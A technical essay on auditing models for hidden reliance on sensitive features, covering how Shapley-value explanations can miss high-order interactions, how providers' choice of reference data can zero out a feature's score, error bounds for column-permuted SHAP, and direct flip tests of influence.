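Adding group membership first raises the value by 0.1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.05. Under interventional averaging, v(group) stays at 0.5 and the Shapley value is 0.

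The 0.1 is the gap between the approval rate in her group and the overall rate. In the decomposition Bordt and von Luxburg derive, a single feature's observational term is always the average output among people who share the feature's value, minus the average over everyone. Any correlation between the feature and an input the model does use can produce such a gap.

The pair's Möbius coefficient is 1 − 0.6 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.1, so an observational explanation also shows an interaction between group and income, even though the model uses only income. Enouen and Liu call this kind of interaction redundant because the two features carry some of the same information. They prefer observational averaging because they think the other two methods overemphasise the model's algebra relative to the statistics of the data. Observational averaging may suit someone studying unequal outcomes. But an auditor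 who wants to know whether the model relies on a feature should use interventional averaging or a baseline, because that question is about the model's algebra.

### A five-bit parity under averaging

Suppose the model again computes the parity of five independent, evenly split bits, but now returns 1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. With the removed bits averaged out, the only nonzero Möbius coefficient is still the one for all five bits together, and it is now 1 or −1 depending on the input.

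Each bit then has a Shapley value of 0.2 or −0.2. These are twice the values for the earlier five-bit parity because the outputs here are 2 apart instead of 1. In a Shapley-Taylor explanation of order 2, each of the ten pairs gets 0.1 or −0.1, and each single bit gets 0. Flipping any one bit changes the output by 2, ten times the size of that bit's Shapley value.

The Shapley values are very different with a baseline of all zeros. For the 16 inputs with an even number of ones, the model's output is the same as at the baseline, and every Shapley value is 0. For the other 16, a total of −2 is split equally among the ones, so the value for each is −2 if there is only one and −0.4 if there are five. Averaging over the reference data removes these accidental zeros, but it also dilutes the score to 0.2 everywhere.

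Averaging the signed scores also hides each bit's influence. Each bit scores 0.2 for half of the inputs and −0.2 for the other half, so its average score is 0. As with the approval rates earlier, looking at subgroups doesn't help, because the average is still 0 if the auditor fixes any four of the five bits. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 0.2.

Auditors should take the absolute value or the square of each score before averaging. A signed average shows only whether a feature tends to raise or lower the output, and a feature that the model uses in combination with others may do both equally often, so its scores can cancel out.

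### Zeros at every real data point

Scientists already commonly average absolute scores to judge which features matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list studies that do this for drinking water, dementia and concrete strength, among others, and ask whether it is safe to discard a feature with a small average.

A feature's Shapley values can average exactly zero over all the real data even when the function depends on that feature. In one counterexample with two features, the data points form a ring in the plane. The function varies with the first feature on the ring, but that feature's Shapley value is 0 at every point there.

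The formula for two features shows how this is possible. At an input x, the first feature's Shapley value is

½ [v(first) − v(none)] + ½ [f(x) − v(second)].

Interventional averaging computes v(first) by combining the first value of x with every second value in the data. Many of these combinations fall in the ring's hole or in the corners, where there are no data. The function's outputs there are included in the average and can offset its outputs on the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give an example on a grid of nine cells, only four of which contain data.

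They chose these functions deliberately, and a trained model is unlikely to produce exact zeros at every data point by accident. Partial offsetting seems more plausible, because training data barely constrain a model's output where there are no data.

### Zeros at every combination

In the ring example, the first feature has some nonzero Shapley values outside the ring, which suggests that the auditor should explain inputs there too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as all possible combinations of the values each feature takes in the data. For two yes-or-no features, it contains all four combinations, even if only three occur in the data.

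By their Theorem 6, a feature's Shapley values are zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the function does not depend on the feature there. This holds for interactions of any order and any correlations between features, whether the reference data are the real data or independent draws from each feature.

All the Shapley values of the two-of-four model can be zero for a single application. But each further application gives another score for the same feature, and a feature's scores can't all be zero.

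The reason is easiest to see with a single baseline, where the same conclusion holds. Suppose the sensitive feature scores zero at every combination:

1. Take an input that differs from the baseline only in the sensitive feature. Its Shapley value is just its own Möbius coefficient, so that coefficient is zero.
2. Take an input that also differs in one other feature. The Shapley value is now the single coefficient plus half of the pair's. The first is zero, so the pair's coefficient is zero as well.
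3. Continue with three differing features, then four, and so on. At each step all the smaller coefficients are already zero, so the new one must be too.

No coefficient that involves the sensitive feature survives, and the feature therefore has no effect on the output.

This step-by-step argument fails with averaged reference data because no input switches the other features off. The proof by Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead splits the Shapley value into two parts, A − B. Part A is a weighted average of v(S) over the sets that contain the sensitive feature, and part B is the same average over the sets without it. B does not depend on the feature, because v(S) averages the feature out whenever S does not contain it. If the Shapley value is zero everywhere, A equals B, so A does not depend on the feature either. The hard part is showing that the operation that turns f into A can be reversed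 without introducing a dependence on the feature. This implies that f does not depend on the feature.

The theorem applies to ordinary Shapley values, but it can fail for the single-feature scores in an order-2 explanation. For the five-bit parity, the order-2 Shapley-Taylor scores of the single bits are zero at all 32 inputs, although the model uses every bit. An auditor who relies on the theorem should therefore compute ordinary Shapley values, even when reviewing an order-2 explanation.

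### How small the average must be

Computed Shapley values are rarely exactly zero, so an auditor needs to know what a small average absolute value guarantees. Theorem 11 of Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives a bound for a model with d features and an output between 0 and 1. It applies when both the reference data and the explained inputs come from the extended distribution, in which each feature varies independently but keeps its own frequencies. If a feature's mean absolute Shapley value is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from the model of at most d²ε.

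The published proof uses the same operators as Theorem 6, but the features are independent here, so a shorter proof is available:

1. Write the model as a sum of terms f_S, one for each set of features, where f_S is the Möbius coefficient of S as a function of the input. As Enouen and Liu explain, for independent features the variances V_S of these terms add up to the variance of the output.
2. Let g be the sum of all the terms that do not involve the sensitive feature. The mean squared difference between f and g is then the sum of V_S over all the sets that contain it. (As a share of the total variance, this sum is the total-effect index, which an auditor can also estimate without Shapley values.)
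3. The feature's Shapley value is the sum of f_S/|S| over the same sets, so its mean square is the sum of V_S/|S|². No set has more than d members, so this is at least 1/d² times the sum in step 2. The squared error is therefore at most d² times the mean squared Shapley value.
4. Because the output lies between 0 and 1, each Shapley value lies between −1 and 1, and its square is no larger than its absolute value. The mean square is therefore at most ε, and the squared error is at most d²ε.

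The guarantee is demanding in practice. With 20 features, it gives a squared error below 0.01 only if the mean absolute score is at most 0.01/400 = 0.000025. A target of 0.01 is not especially strict. If the output is yes or no and the sensitive feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each input where the feature matters contributes 0.25 to the squared error, so at an error of 0.01, changing the feature changes the decision for 4% of inputs.

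Most of the loss comes from step 4. An auditor can skip that step by averaging the squared scores and using the bound from step 3. The table compares the two requirements for a squared error of 0.01. The last column gives the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared score.

| Number of features | Largest allowed mean absolute score | Largest allowed root mean square |
|---|---|---|
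| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.000025 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The squared version cannot be improved without further assumptions, because a parity of all d features meets it exactly. With outputs of 0 and 1, each bit of a 20-bit parity has a score of 0.025 in absolute value. Multiplying the square of that score by 20² = 400 gives 0.25, the true squared error.

Sampling noise makes the difference between the two versions more important. Suppose a feature's true scores are all zero, but each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.001. The mean absolute score will be about 0.0008, roughly 30 times the limit for 20 features. The root mean square will be about 0.001, well below its limit of 0.005.

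If a score is above the limit, the theorem gives no guarantee at that level, but the model may not rely heavily on the feature. For 20 features, the original bound gives no information once the mean absolute score is above 0.000625, because the squared error cannot exceed 0.25 for outputs between 0 and 1.

Most auditors will approximate Shapley values with KernelSHAP, the most popular method, which evaluates v on randomly selected sets and fits a weighted regression to the results. Theorem 12 gives nearly the same bound for KernelSHAP scores. The squared error is at most d²(ε + η), where η is the gap between the computed average and the value that KernelSHAP would reach with unlimited samples. The bound holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true Shapley values poorly.

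Bhattacharjee and colleagues define η exactly but do not derive how fast it shrinks as the sample grows. They instead cite earlier work in which KernelSHAP converged quickly. η is also multiplied by d², so with 20 features, the sum of ε and η must stay below 0.000025 to guarantee an error below 0.01.

### Permuting the columns

The extended distribution sounds abstract, but it is easy to sample from. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the following procedure for a data table with one row per person and one column per feature:

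1. Shuffle each column separately, using an independent random order for each.
2. Give the shuffled table to KernelSHAP as the data, so that it supplies both the reference rows and the inputs to explain.
3. Take the absolute value of the sensitive feature's score in every row, and average.

Shuffling each column separately keeps its values and their frequencies but breaks the links between columns. If the original rows are a student of 24, a manager of 45 and a retired person of 70, the shuffled table might contain a retired person of 24, a student of 45 and a manager of 70. This requires no change to the SHAP software.

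Shuffling samples only part of the extended support. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a table of 10,000 rows contains fewer than 1% of them. If the sensitive feature matters in only a few combinations, the shuffled table may include none of them.

Shuffling also changes how common each combination of traits is. Suppose 5% of applicants are self-employed, 5% are new to the area, and 4% are both. After shuffling, about 0.25% of rows have both traits. If the model uses the sensitive feature for exactly these people, the feature affects 4% of real applicants but about 0.25% of shuffled rows. The theorem's error bound applies to the shuffled rows. An auditor can partly guard against this by also explaining the real rows and by looking at the largest scores as well as the average.

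### The objection that the inputs are unrealistic

Shuffled rows can describe people who do not exist, such as a retired 24-year-old or a pregnant man. One can object that a model's behaviour on such inputs harms nobody and is not evidence of how it treats real applicants. Researchers call this the off-manifold problem, and Enouen and Liu cite it as a reason to prefer observational averaging.

Interventional SHAP evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations of feature values, whichever inputs the auditor chooses to explain. If the auditor explains only real rows, those combinations still enter the calculation, but the auditor doesn't see their scores. The ring example works because SHAP evaluates the model on inputs the auditor doesn't explain.

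The objection is also much weaker against a zero score than against a nonzero one. The extended support contains all the real data, so if the model doesn't depend on a feature anywhere there, it doesn't depend on it for real people either. A nonzero score might arise only because the feature matters for impossible inputs, so an auditor who finds one should look for a realistic applicant whose output changes with the feature before concluding that the model uses it in practice.

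Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods than Shapley values exist for eliminating features, and they offer column permutation as a correction for people who already rely on SHAP. It seems right to treat it the same way in an audit. Column permutation improves on the usual average with little extra work, but the bound is too weak to certify most models.

### Who should choose the reference data

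So far, we have assumed that the auditor is free to choose the reference data. In practice, the company that built the model often computes the explanation, and its interests may differ from those of the people affected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that researchers have already shown how to build an unfair model that looks fair under SHAP.

A provider can influence an explanation without tampering with anything. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) identify four choices that shape an explanation: the method, its parameters, the exact form of the model, and the reference data. Each choice usually has several defensible options. In one of their examples, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of diabetes predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a case where both models made the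 same prediction.

Bordt and colleagues isolate the effect of the reference data by explaining one prediction of one model twice. The first explanation draws its reference data only from people in the same group, and the second uses the whole data set. The attribution moves almost entirely from one feature to another.

The XOR lender from the first example behaves in the same way. The table gives the Shapley values for the black woman whose application it refused, with every kind of applicant in a sample equally common:

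| Reference data | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| One white man | 0 | 0 |
| All applicants | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Black applicants only | 0 | −0.5 |
| Women only | −0.5 | 0 |

If an applicant is black and so are all the reference applicants, replacing her race with theirs never changes it, so race gets a score of zero whatever the model does. This choice of reference data can still look reasonable, since it is natural to compare an applicant with similar people. An auditor who receives a score of zero should therefore ask for the reference data and check that they contain other values of the sensitive feature, combined with a wide range of values of the other features.

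Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly, using an independent reference data set that she chooses. They consider explanations useless once she has that access, though they acknowledge that it is unclear how much she can establish from queries alone. Calling explanations useless is a little too strong, because Theorem 6 shows that Shapley values can carry information about reliance if the examiner computes them herself over the extended support. But the advice is sound for explanations that somebody else has computed.

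An examiner with access to the source code and the training data can confirm that the provider implemented the method properly and chose sensible parameters. She still can't show that the provider's reference data were wrong, because there is no single correct explanation to compare the provider's explanation with.

### Checking an explanation that a provider supplies

Sometimes the auditor cannot query the model freely and has only the decisions and explanations that the provider has issued. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines what a regulator or a group of users can learn by pooling these decisions and explanations. The paper treats a local explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the explained person. The auditor needs the model's decisions for several other people in that region to check the rule.

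This takes more data when the regions are smaller. If a region spans half the range of each of 20 independent, evenly spread features, it contains about one person in a million. A pool of 10,000 cases would then usually contain nobody else in the region, and the auditor could not tell an accurate explanation from an invented one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing from decisions and explanations alone is often practically impossible in high dimensions, and that auditors need more access to the model. Even a successful check would not justify trusting the provider, because an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead in other ways.

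Their result covers several popular methods but not Shapley values, which do not come with a region or a local rule. There is no reason to think Shapley values are easier to verify. Recomputing one requires the model's output for artificial combinations of features, and a collection of real decisions contains few such combinations. The auditor can check that the Shapley values add up to the right total, but very different sets of values would pass that check.

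*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cryptographic alternative in which the provider first commits to a fixed model without revealing it. With each decision and explanation, the provider then supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This lets the customer verify that the committed model produced the explanation and that the provider followed the stated procedure, without seeing the private data behind the computation. Both sides contribute to the random numbers that determine the samples, so the provider cannot pick convenient ones. In tests on neural networks, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and verifying it took 0.12 seconds.

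The system covers LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near the explained input, but not SHAP. A similar proof for Shapley values would rule out invented scores and substituted models, but the choice of reference data would still have to be checked separately. For example, a provider could give a valid proof that the black woman's race scores 0 against a white male baseline.

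## Measuring how much of the model lies beyond the explained order

An explanation can be calculated correctly from suitable reference data and still leave out everything the model does through interactions among more features than the explained order covers. The scores alone don't show how much is missing. An auditor who can query the model can find out by using the scores to predict its outputs and comparing the predictions with the actual outputs.

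### Rebuilding outputs from the scores

The Möbius coefficients of all subsets of S add up to v(S), so a complete list of coefficients reproduces every output. A truncated explanation has scores only for small sets, so its prediction for v(S) is v(none) plus the scores of all listed subsets of S.

The auditor draws random sets S, computes the true v(S) for each one, and summarises the errors as

R² = 1 − Σ (v(S) − prediction)² / Σ (v(S) − average v)².

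An R² of 1 means the scores reproduce every output. An R² of 0 means they are no more accurate than always predicting the average output, and a negative value means they are less accurate than that.

For the two-of-four fraud model, with four markers in the application and none in the baseline, there are 16 sets to predict:

| Order-2 explanation | 1 marker kept | 2 kept | 3 kept | 4 kept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
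| True output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Möbius coefficients, cut off at order 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | −18.2 |
| Least-squares fit | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.40 |

The all-zero explanations fail this check. The last row comes from an ordinary regression of v(S) on single features and pairs, with a free constant, so no order-2 list can do better than 0.40. If the regression fits well and the explanation doesn't, the index predicts poorly, but the order may be high enough. Here the regression also fits badly, so describing the model requires interactions of three or more markers.

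The sets used for checking must not have been used to compute the scores. An order-2 explanation of 20 features contains 210 scores, and a regression with 210 free parameters can match 210 outputs perfectly even if it predicts all other outputs badly.

How the auditor draws the sets also matters. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each of 20 features, about 96% of the sets will contain between 6 and 14 features. Sets that keep nearly all the features, and so stay closest to the real applicant, will barely affect the measured error. It is safer to draw the size of each set first and to report the error separately for each size.

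### What a high R² leaves room for

Suppose a lender scores applicants on five independent, evenly split attributes, each coded 1 or −1. The fifth is the sensitive feature, and the score is

0.5 + 0.098(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 0.04·x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅.

The four single effects have a combined variance of 4 × 0.098² = 0.0384. The parity term has an amplitude of 0.04 and a variance of 0.0016, so the total variance is 0.04. An explanation that lists only the four single effects therefore has an R² of 0.0384/0.04 = 0.96 over all possible applicants. Yet flipping the sensitive feature reverses the sign of the parity term and changes every applicant's score by 0.08.

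This effect is large if the lender approves scores above 0.5. For 37.5% of applicants, two of the first four attributes are 1 and two are −1, so the single effects cancel. These applicants score 0.54 if the sensitive feature is 1 and 0.46 if it is −1, so the feature alone determines whether they get a loan. Overall, the lender approves 69% of applicants whose sensitive feature is 1 and 31% of those whose sensitive feature is −1.

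The cut-off has turned a five-way interaction in the score into a visible difference in approval rates, so auditors should explain the final decision as well as the score.

A general bound shows how high R² would have to be. Suppose that the explanation's predictions do not involve the sensitive feature, that this feature is yes-or-no and evenly split, and that all features are independent. Every term that involves the feature then counts as error, so these terms have a combined variance of at most (1 − R²) times the variance of the score. A flip reverses their signs, so the root-mean-square change from flipping the feature is at most

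2 × √((1 − R²) × variance of the score).

The lender's score reaches this limit exactly. With the same variance of 0.04, the limits are:

| R² | Largest root-mean-square change from a flip |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.080 |
| 0.99 | 0.040 |
| 0.999 | 0.013 |
| 0.9999 | 0.004 |

These figures use R² computed over all combinations of attributes, while an R² for one explained applicant covers only masked versions of that applicant. A high R² shows that the explanation captures most of the model's behaviour, but the sensitive feature may account for only a small part of that behaviour and still decide many cases.

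### A residual for each feature

Kumar and colleagues proposed a measure for individual features in 2021, the Shapley residual. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, describe it as a way to quantify how far a model violates the assumption that feature effects simply add up. The calculation for one feature goes as follows:

1. Compute v for every set of features, and join two sets with an edge if they differ by one feature.
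2. On each edge that adds the chosen feature, write the resulting change in v. Write 0 on all other edges.
3. Find the function of sets, starting at 0 for the empty set, whose differences along the edges come closest to these numbers in the least-squares sense. Its value for the full set is the feature's Shapley value.
4. The residual is what remains on the edges after subtracting those differences.

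For the XOR lender with the white male baseline, adding race changes the output by +1 if gender is at its baseline value and by −1 if it is not. The two edges that add gender have the value 0. The closest function is 0 for no features, ½ for race, ½ for gender and 0 for both. Race therefore has a Shapley value of zero, but its residual is ½ or −½ on all four edges.

A zero residual means that adding the feature always changes v by the same amount, which is the feature's Shapley value. If the Shapley value is also zero, the feature has no effect in any masked version of the explained input. This result covers only that input and the chosen reference data.

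To compare features, an auditor can divide the sum of squared residuals by the sum of squared changes from step 2. This ratio is 0 for a feature that only acts alone and ½ for the XOR lender. For a parity of k bits against a single opposite baseline, it is 1 − 1/k, or 0.8 for five bits.

The obstacle is again the amount of computation needed to find v for every set. Singhvi and colleagues consider exact residuals impractical to compute for language models, so they measured interactions between pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) in GPT-2 and BERT. The interactions weakened as the tokens got further apart or further from the word to be predicted. Measuring pairs can't rule out interactions among five tokens.

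### Raising the order one step at a time

Another check is to compute explanations of order 1, 2, 3 and so on, and see whether the scores change. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that n-Shapley values of different orders differ only if the model contains interactions above the lower order. Any change beyond sampling error therefore shows that such interactions exist.

Scores that stay put are weaker evidence. The n-Shapley values of the two-of-four model, for example, stay at zero until order 4.

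The five-bit parity, with the removed bits averaged out, behaves differently. If the model's output for the explained input is 1, each single bit has these scores:

| Order of the explanation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of each single bit | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0 |

Single-feature scores never change between orders 3 and 4 or between orders 5 and 6, whatever the model, so an auditor who stopped at order 4 might wrongly conclude that the scores had settled. When the order rises to n, the method adds a multiple of the Bernoulli number with index n − 1 to each single-feature score, and the Bernoulli numbers with indices 3, 5, 7 and so on are all zero. For pairs, the steps without change are from 4 to 5 and from 6 to 7. An auditor should therefore compare scores for sets of every size and not stop after a single step without change.

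One way to save time is to look for larger interactions only among features that already interact in pairs. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) use a shortcut of this kind in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*. Their method divides the features into groups so that the sum of the groups' separate outputs comes close to the model's output, with a penalty for large groups. Two features can share a group only if they are linked by a chain of pairs whose average interactions each differ significantly from zero.

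Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this test can wrongly exclude pairs whose average interaction is zero, although it worked well in their evaluation. In three-bit parity with a single baseline, for example, the pairs had Shapley interaction and Banzhaf scores of zero, so the test would separate three features that matter only together.

### The average degree of interaction

Bordt and von Luxburg suggest summarising a whole model by its average degree of variable interaction. With f_S again standing for the Möbius coefficient of S as a function of the input, under interventional averaging, the formula is

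average degree = E[Σ |S|·|f_S(x)|] / E[Σ |f_S(x)|].

E is the average over inputs, and the sums run over all sets. The formula gives the average order of the model's terms, with larger terms counting for more. A model that adds up separate effects has degree 1, and a five-bit parity has degree 5.

Like R², the average degree can hide a small term. For the lender with the five attributes, leaving out the constant, it is (0.392 × 1 + 0.04 × 5)/(0.392 + 0.04) = 1.37, so the model looks almost additive. If the auditor restricts both sums to sets that contain the sensitive feature, the average degree is 5, because this feature appears only in the five-way term.

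### How many samples the measurements need

All of these measures depend on v(S), which the auditor usually has to estimate from a sample when it is an average over reference data. In Bordt and von Luxburg's checkerboard experiment, the spurious lower-order effects disappeared for a three-way interaction as the sample grew, but even a million samples for each value of v were too few to estimate a seven-way interaction accurately.

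Sampling error helps to explain the difference. The coefficient of a set of k features is a signed sum of 2^k values of v, so if the errors in these values are independent, each extra feature doubles the number of samples needed for the same precision. With a million samples of an evenly split yes-or-no output, each value of v has an error of about 0.0005. The absolute errors then add up to roughly 0.005 over the seven coefficients of a three-way checkerboard and 0.19 over the 127 coefficients of a seven-way checkerboard, compared with a true term of 0.5.

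The same problem appeared with a trained nearest-neighbour model of travel data. With 500 samples, its decomposition included interactions of orders 4 and 5, some of which vanished with 5,000 samples. Using all 133,549 training rows barely changed the decomposition overall. Single-feature effects were already precise at 500 samples, but many small high-order coefficients were still imprecise at 5,000.

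An auditor can therefore rely on a summary such as the average degree sooner than on any individual high-order coefficient. A small nonzero score for the sensitive feature may also be sampling error, and the simplest check is to repeat the estimate with ten times as many samples.

### Interaction orders in trained models

Auditors could worry less about truncation if trained models rarely contained high-order interactions. The available measurements of how common these interactions are give conflicting results, and most are a few years old.

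In 2023, Bordt and von Luxburg compared additive models, boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on four data sets: two from US census records, one on German credit and one on iris flowers. The average degree varied widely between model types. An additive model has no interactions by construction, while a random forest that predicted income relied on very high-order interactions. On the more complex data sets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the additive model. The data sets had few features because the method needs the complete decomposition.

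Xu and colleagues give a similar example from a model of bike rentals, where 751 of the 1,024 possible terms for one prediction were nonzero. A count like this doesn't measure how large the terms are, and sampling errors alone can make a term nonzero.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) report the opposite pattern for neural networks in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. They measured interactions in image, point-cloud and tabular models, and found that a small number of terms had much larger effects than the rest. In three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B), high-order interactions were usually close to zero on a question-answering data set. They also prove that interactions must be sparse under certain conditions, one of which is that there are no interactions above some order. The theorem therefore can't show that high-order terms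 are absent, and Ren and colleagues admit that exceptions occur in real applications.

Their definition of a strong interaction excludes terms smaller than 5% of the largest one, which is reasonable for summarising how a network works. An auditor can't ignore such terms, because a small term may be the only one that involves the sensitive feature. In the five-attribute score above, the parity term is about 40% as large as each single effect, but a term one-tenth of that size would fall below the threshold and still change every score. These language models are also far smaller than those in use in 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

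### Why ordinary training seldom produces a pure parity

Gradient descent gives a more general reason to expect few pure parities in trained models. It trains a network by repeatedly making small changes to the weights that reduce the error on the training examples. This works well if a partial solution already reduces the error. But with a parity, knowing all but one of the relevant bits is no better than guessing.

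Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four relevant bits, hidden among d random bits coded 1 and −1:

- staircase: z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- parity: z₁z₂z₃z₄

With the staircase, the network can first learn z₁ from the single term, which makes z₁z₂ easier to find, and so on. With the parity, it has to find all four bits at once, and at the start of training the gradient's correlation with them is only about d^(−3/2) for d input bits, or 0.001 for 100 bits.

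They measure this difficulty by a function's leap, which is the largest number of new features any term introduces when the terms are arranged in the order that makes learning easiest. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the parity. They conjecture that a network needs about d steps for a leap of 1 and about d^(L−1) steps for a larger leap L, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For d = 100 bits, that would be roughly 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the parity.

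Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture only for two-layer networks, normally distributed inputs and a modified training procedure. They also ran an experiment on 100 bits with terms of order 1, 5, 9 and 14, each containing the previous one. The network learned the terms in that order, with plateaus between them. An earlier paper, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), showed that a leap of 1 is necessary for learning in about d steps, and sufficient except for special choices of coefficients. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this theory effectively covers only terms whose degree stays fixed as d grows, and defines a broader class that includes terms of high degree.

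Networks can still learn parities. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak 2022) reports that a variety of networks learned parities of k bits hidden among n, in a number of steps that grows roughly like n to a power proportional to k. Learning looked sudden because the networks' steady earlier progress did not show up in the loss or error. Learning also takes fewer steps when there are few features. With 20 features, a common size for a credit table, the formula of Abbe and colleagues gives 20³ = 8,000 steps for a four-way parity.

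These results also offer less reassurance about sensitive features than they might seem to. In the staircase, the fourth bit appears only in the four-way term. If it is the sensitive feature, a list of Möbius coefficients up to order 3 will not mention it, but the function still has a leap of 1 and belongs to the kind that networks learn quickly. The same is true of the five-attribute lender, whose five-way term adds only one feature to those that already have single effects. Gradient descent has difficulty with interactions that have no lower-order terms leading up to them, but those lower-order terms don't have to include the sensitive feature. (The interactions that researchers have found in language models also tend to be hierarchical.)

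The theory describes how fast a network learns a term present in its training target, but not how often real lending or hiring data contain such terms.

### Parity in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a further difficulty with parity. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain it through average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For a parity of all n input bits, this number is n. They prove that when sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, tiny random changes to the transformer's weights substantially change its outputs on long inputs. The weight settings that compute such functions are therefore isolated, and training is unlikely to find them.

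Their experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits are consistent with this. The solutions for parity became more fragile as the input got longer, while those for three less sensitive functions stayed far more stable.

A sensitive feature in a long prompt, however, may involve only a few of its tokens. If the output depends on a parity of five tokens among 1,000, its average sensitivity is only 5, so the theorem places no meaningful limit on it. Hahn and Rofin cite earlier experiments in which transformers learned such sparse parities well. The difficulty also disappears if the model writes down intermediate results, because each step then depends on only a few values. In Hahn and Rofin's test, such solutions remained stable for inputs of around 300 bits.

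Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, reach a stronger conclusion about transformers with random weights. For long enough inputs, with probability 1, such a transformer has some inputs where no single bit flip changes the output. A parity, even of only a few bits, has no such inputs, so a random transformer does not compute it.

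But the same result also rules out a function that copies the first bit, and Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn that function reliably at moderate lengths. The result therefore can't show that a model is less likely to rely on a five-way interaction than on a single token. In their training experiments, transformers failed to learn full parities, and sparse parities showed similar patterns. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier findings that Hahn and Rofin cite, so the evidence on short parities is mixed.

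### High-order interactions late in training

Networks can also acquire high-order interactions that the task does not require. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, tracked interactions while training several kinds of network on images, text and point clouds. Before training, the randomly initialized networks contained mainly medium-order interactions. Training first removed most of the medium- and high-order interactions and strengthened the low-order ones. The networks then gradually learned interactions of increasingly high order.

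This second phase began at about the time the gap between training loss and test loss started to grow. That gap is the usual sign of overfitting, where a network learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Ren and colleagues interpret the late high-order interactions as overfitting. They counted only interactions above a size threshold, and for images they used ten patches as the input features, so the results describe fairly coarse interactions.

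Overfitting could plausibly lead a model to use a sensitive feature by accident. In a small data set, a combination of five or six attributes may single out one person, and a model that memorises her outcome may use her sex or age as one of those attributes. An auditor should ask for the training and test losses, and look more carefully for high-order terms if the gap between them is large. A small gap is only weak evidence against such terms, since a staircase in the data can produce them without overfitting.

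A model that nobody designed to use the sensitive feature is therefore unlikely to use it through a pure parity of many features. The feature more likely modifies lower-order effects that the explanation already shows, or appears in many small terms left by overfitting. When R² is high and the scores stay stable as the order rises, large accidental reliance is less likely, but the bound above still allows small effects that matter near a cut-off.

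These arguments don't apply to a model that somebody built to depend on the feature. A parity is hard to learn because the model has to learn which features to combine, but a developer who already knows them doesn't need to search. Hahn and Rofin note that transformers can represent parity even though they rarely learn it in training. An auditor who has reason to suspect intent therefore can't assume that the model doesn't compute a function just because the function is hard to learn.

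## Testing directly whether the output changes with the feature

An auditor who can query the model can change only the sensitive feature in an application, run the model on both versions and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, the model relies on the feature, and the pair of applications proves it. This flip test doesn't require a baseline, an interaction index, a decomposition or a guess about what kind of function the model learned.

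Flipping the sensitive marker changes the two-of-four fraud model's output for 12 of the 16 possible applications, so the model would probably fail this test on the first application tried, even though its explanations are all zero.

### Influence counts every order in full

A feature's influence is the share of inputs for which flipping the feature changes a yes-or-no output. O'Donnell (2021), a textbook on functions of bits, introduces the idea through elections, where a voter's influence is the probability that her vote decides the result when everyone votes at random. The fraud marker has an influence of 0.75.

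To see how influence treats interactions, code every bit and the output as 1 or −1. The parity of a set S, written χ_S(x), is then the product of the bits in S. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), summed over all sets S.

The weight f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S, and it equals the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. If the bits are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, the influence of feature i is

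Inf_i = Σ f̂(S)², summed over all sets S that contain i.

O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a set of lecture notes, give a short proof, which runs essentially as follows:

1. Take half the difference between f(x) and the output after the flip. This is 1 or −1 where the flip changes the output and 0 elsewhere, so its average square is the influence.
2. Flipping feature i reverses the sign of every parity that contains it and leaves the other parities alone. Half the difference is therefore the sum of f̂(S)χ_S(x) over the sets that contain i.
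3. The product of two different parities averages to zero. Squaring the sum and averaging it therefore leaves only the squared coefficients.

An interaction among twelve features therefore adds as much to the influence of each as a single-feature effect with the same coefficient would. In the fraud model, each pair of markers has a coefficient of −1/4, the full set of four has 3/4, and single markers and triples have 0. Each marker belongs to three pairs and the full set, so its influence is 3 × (−1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.75, which matches the direct count.

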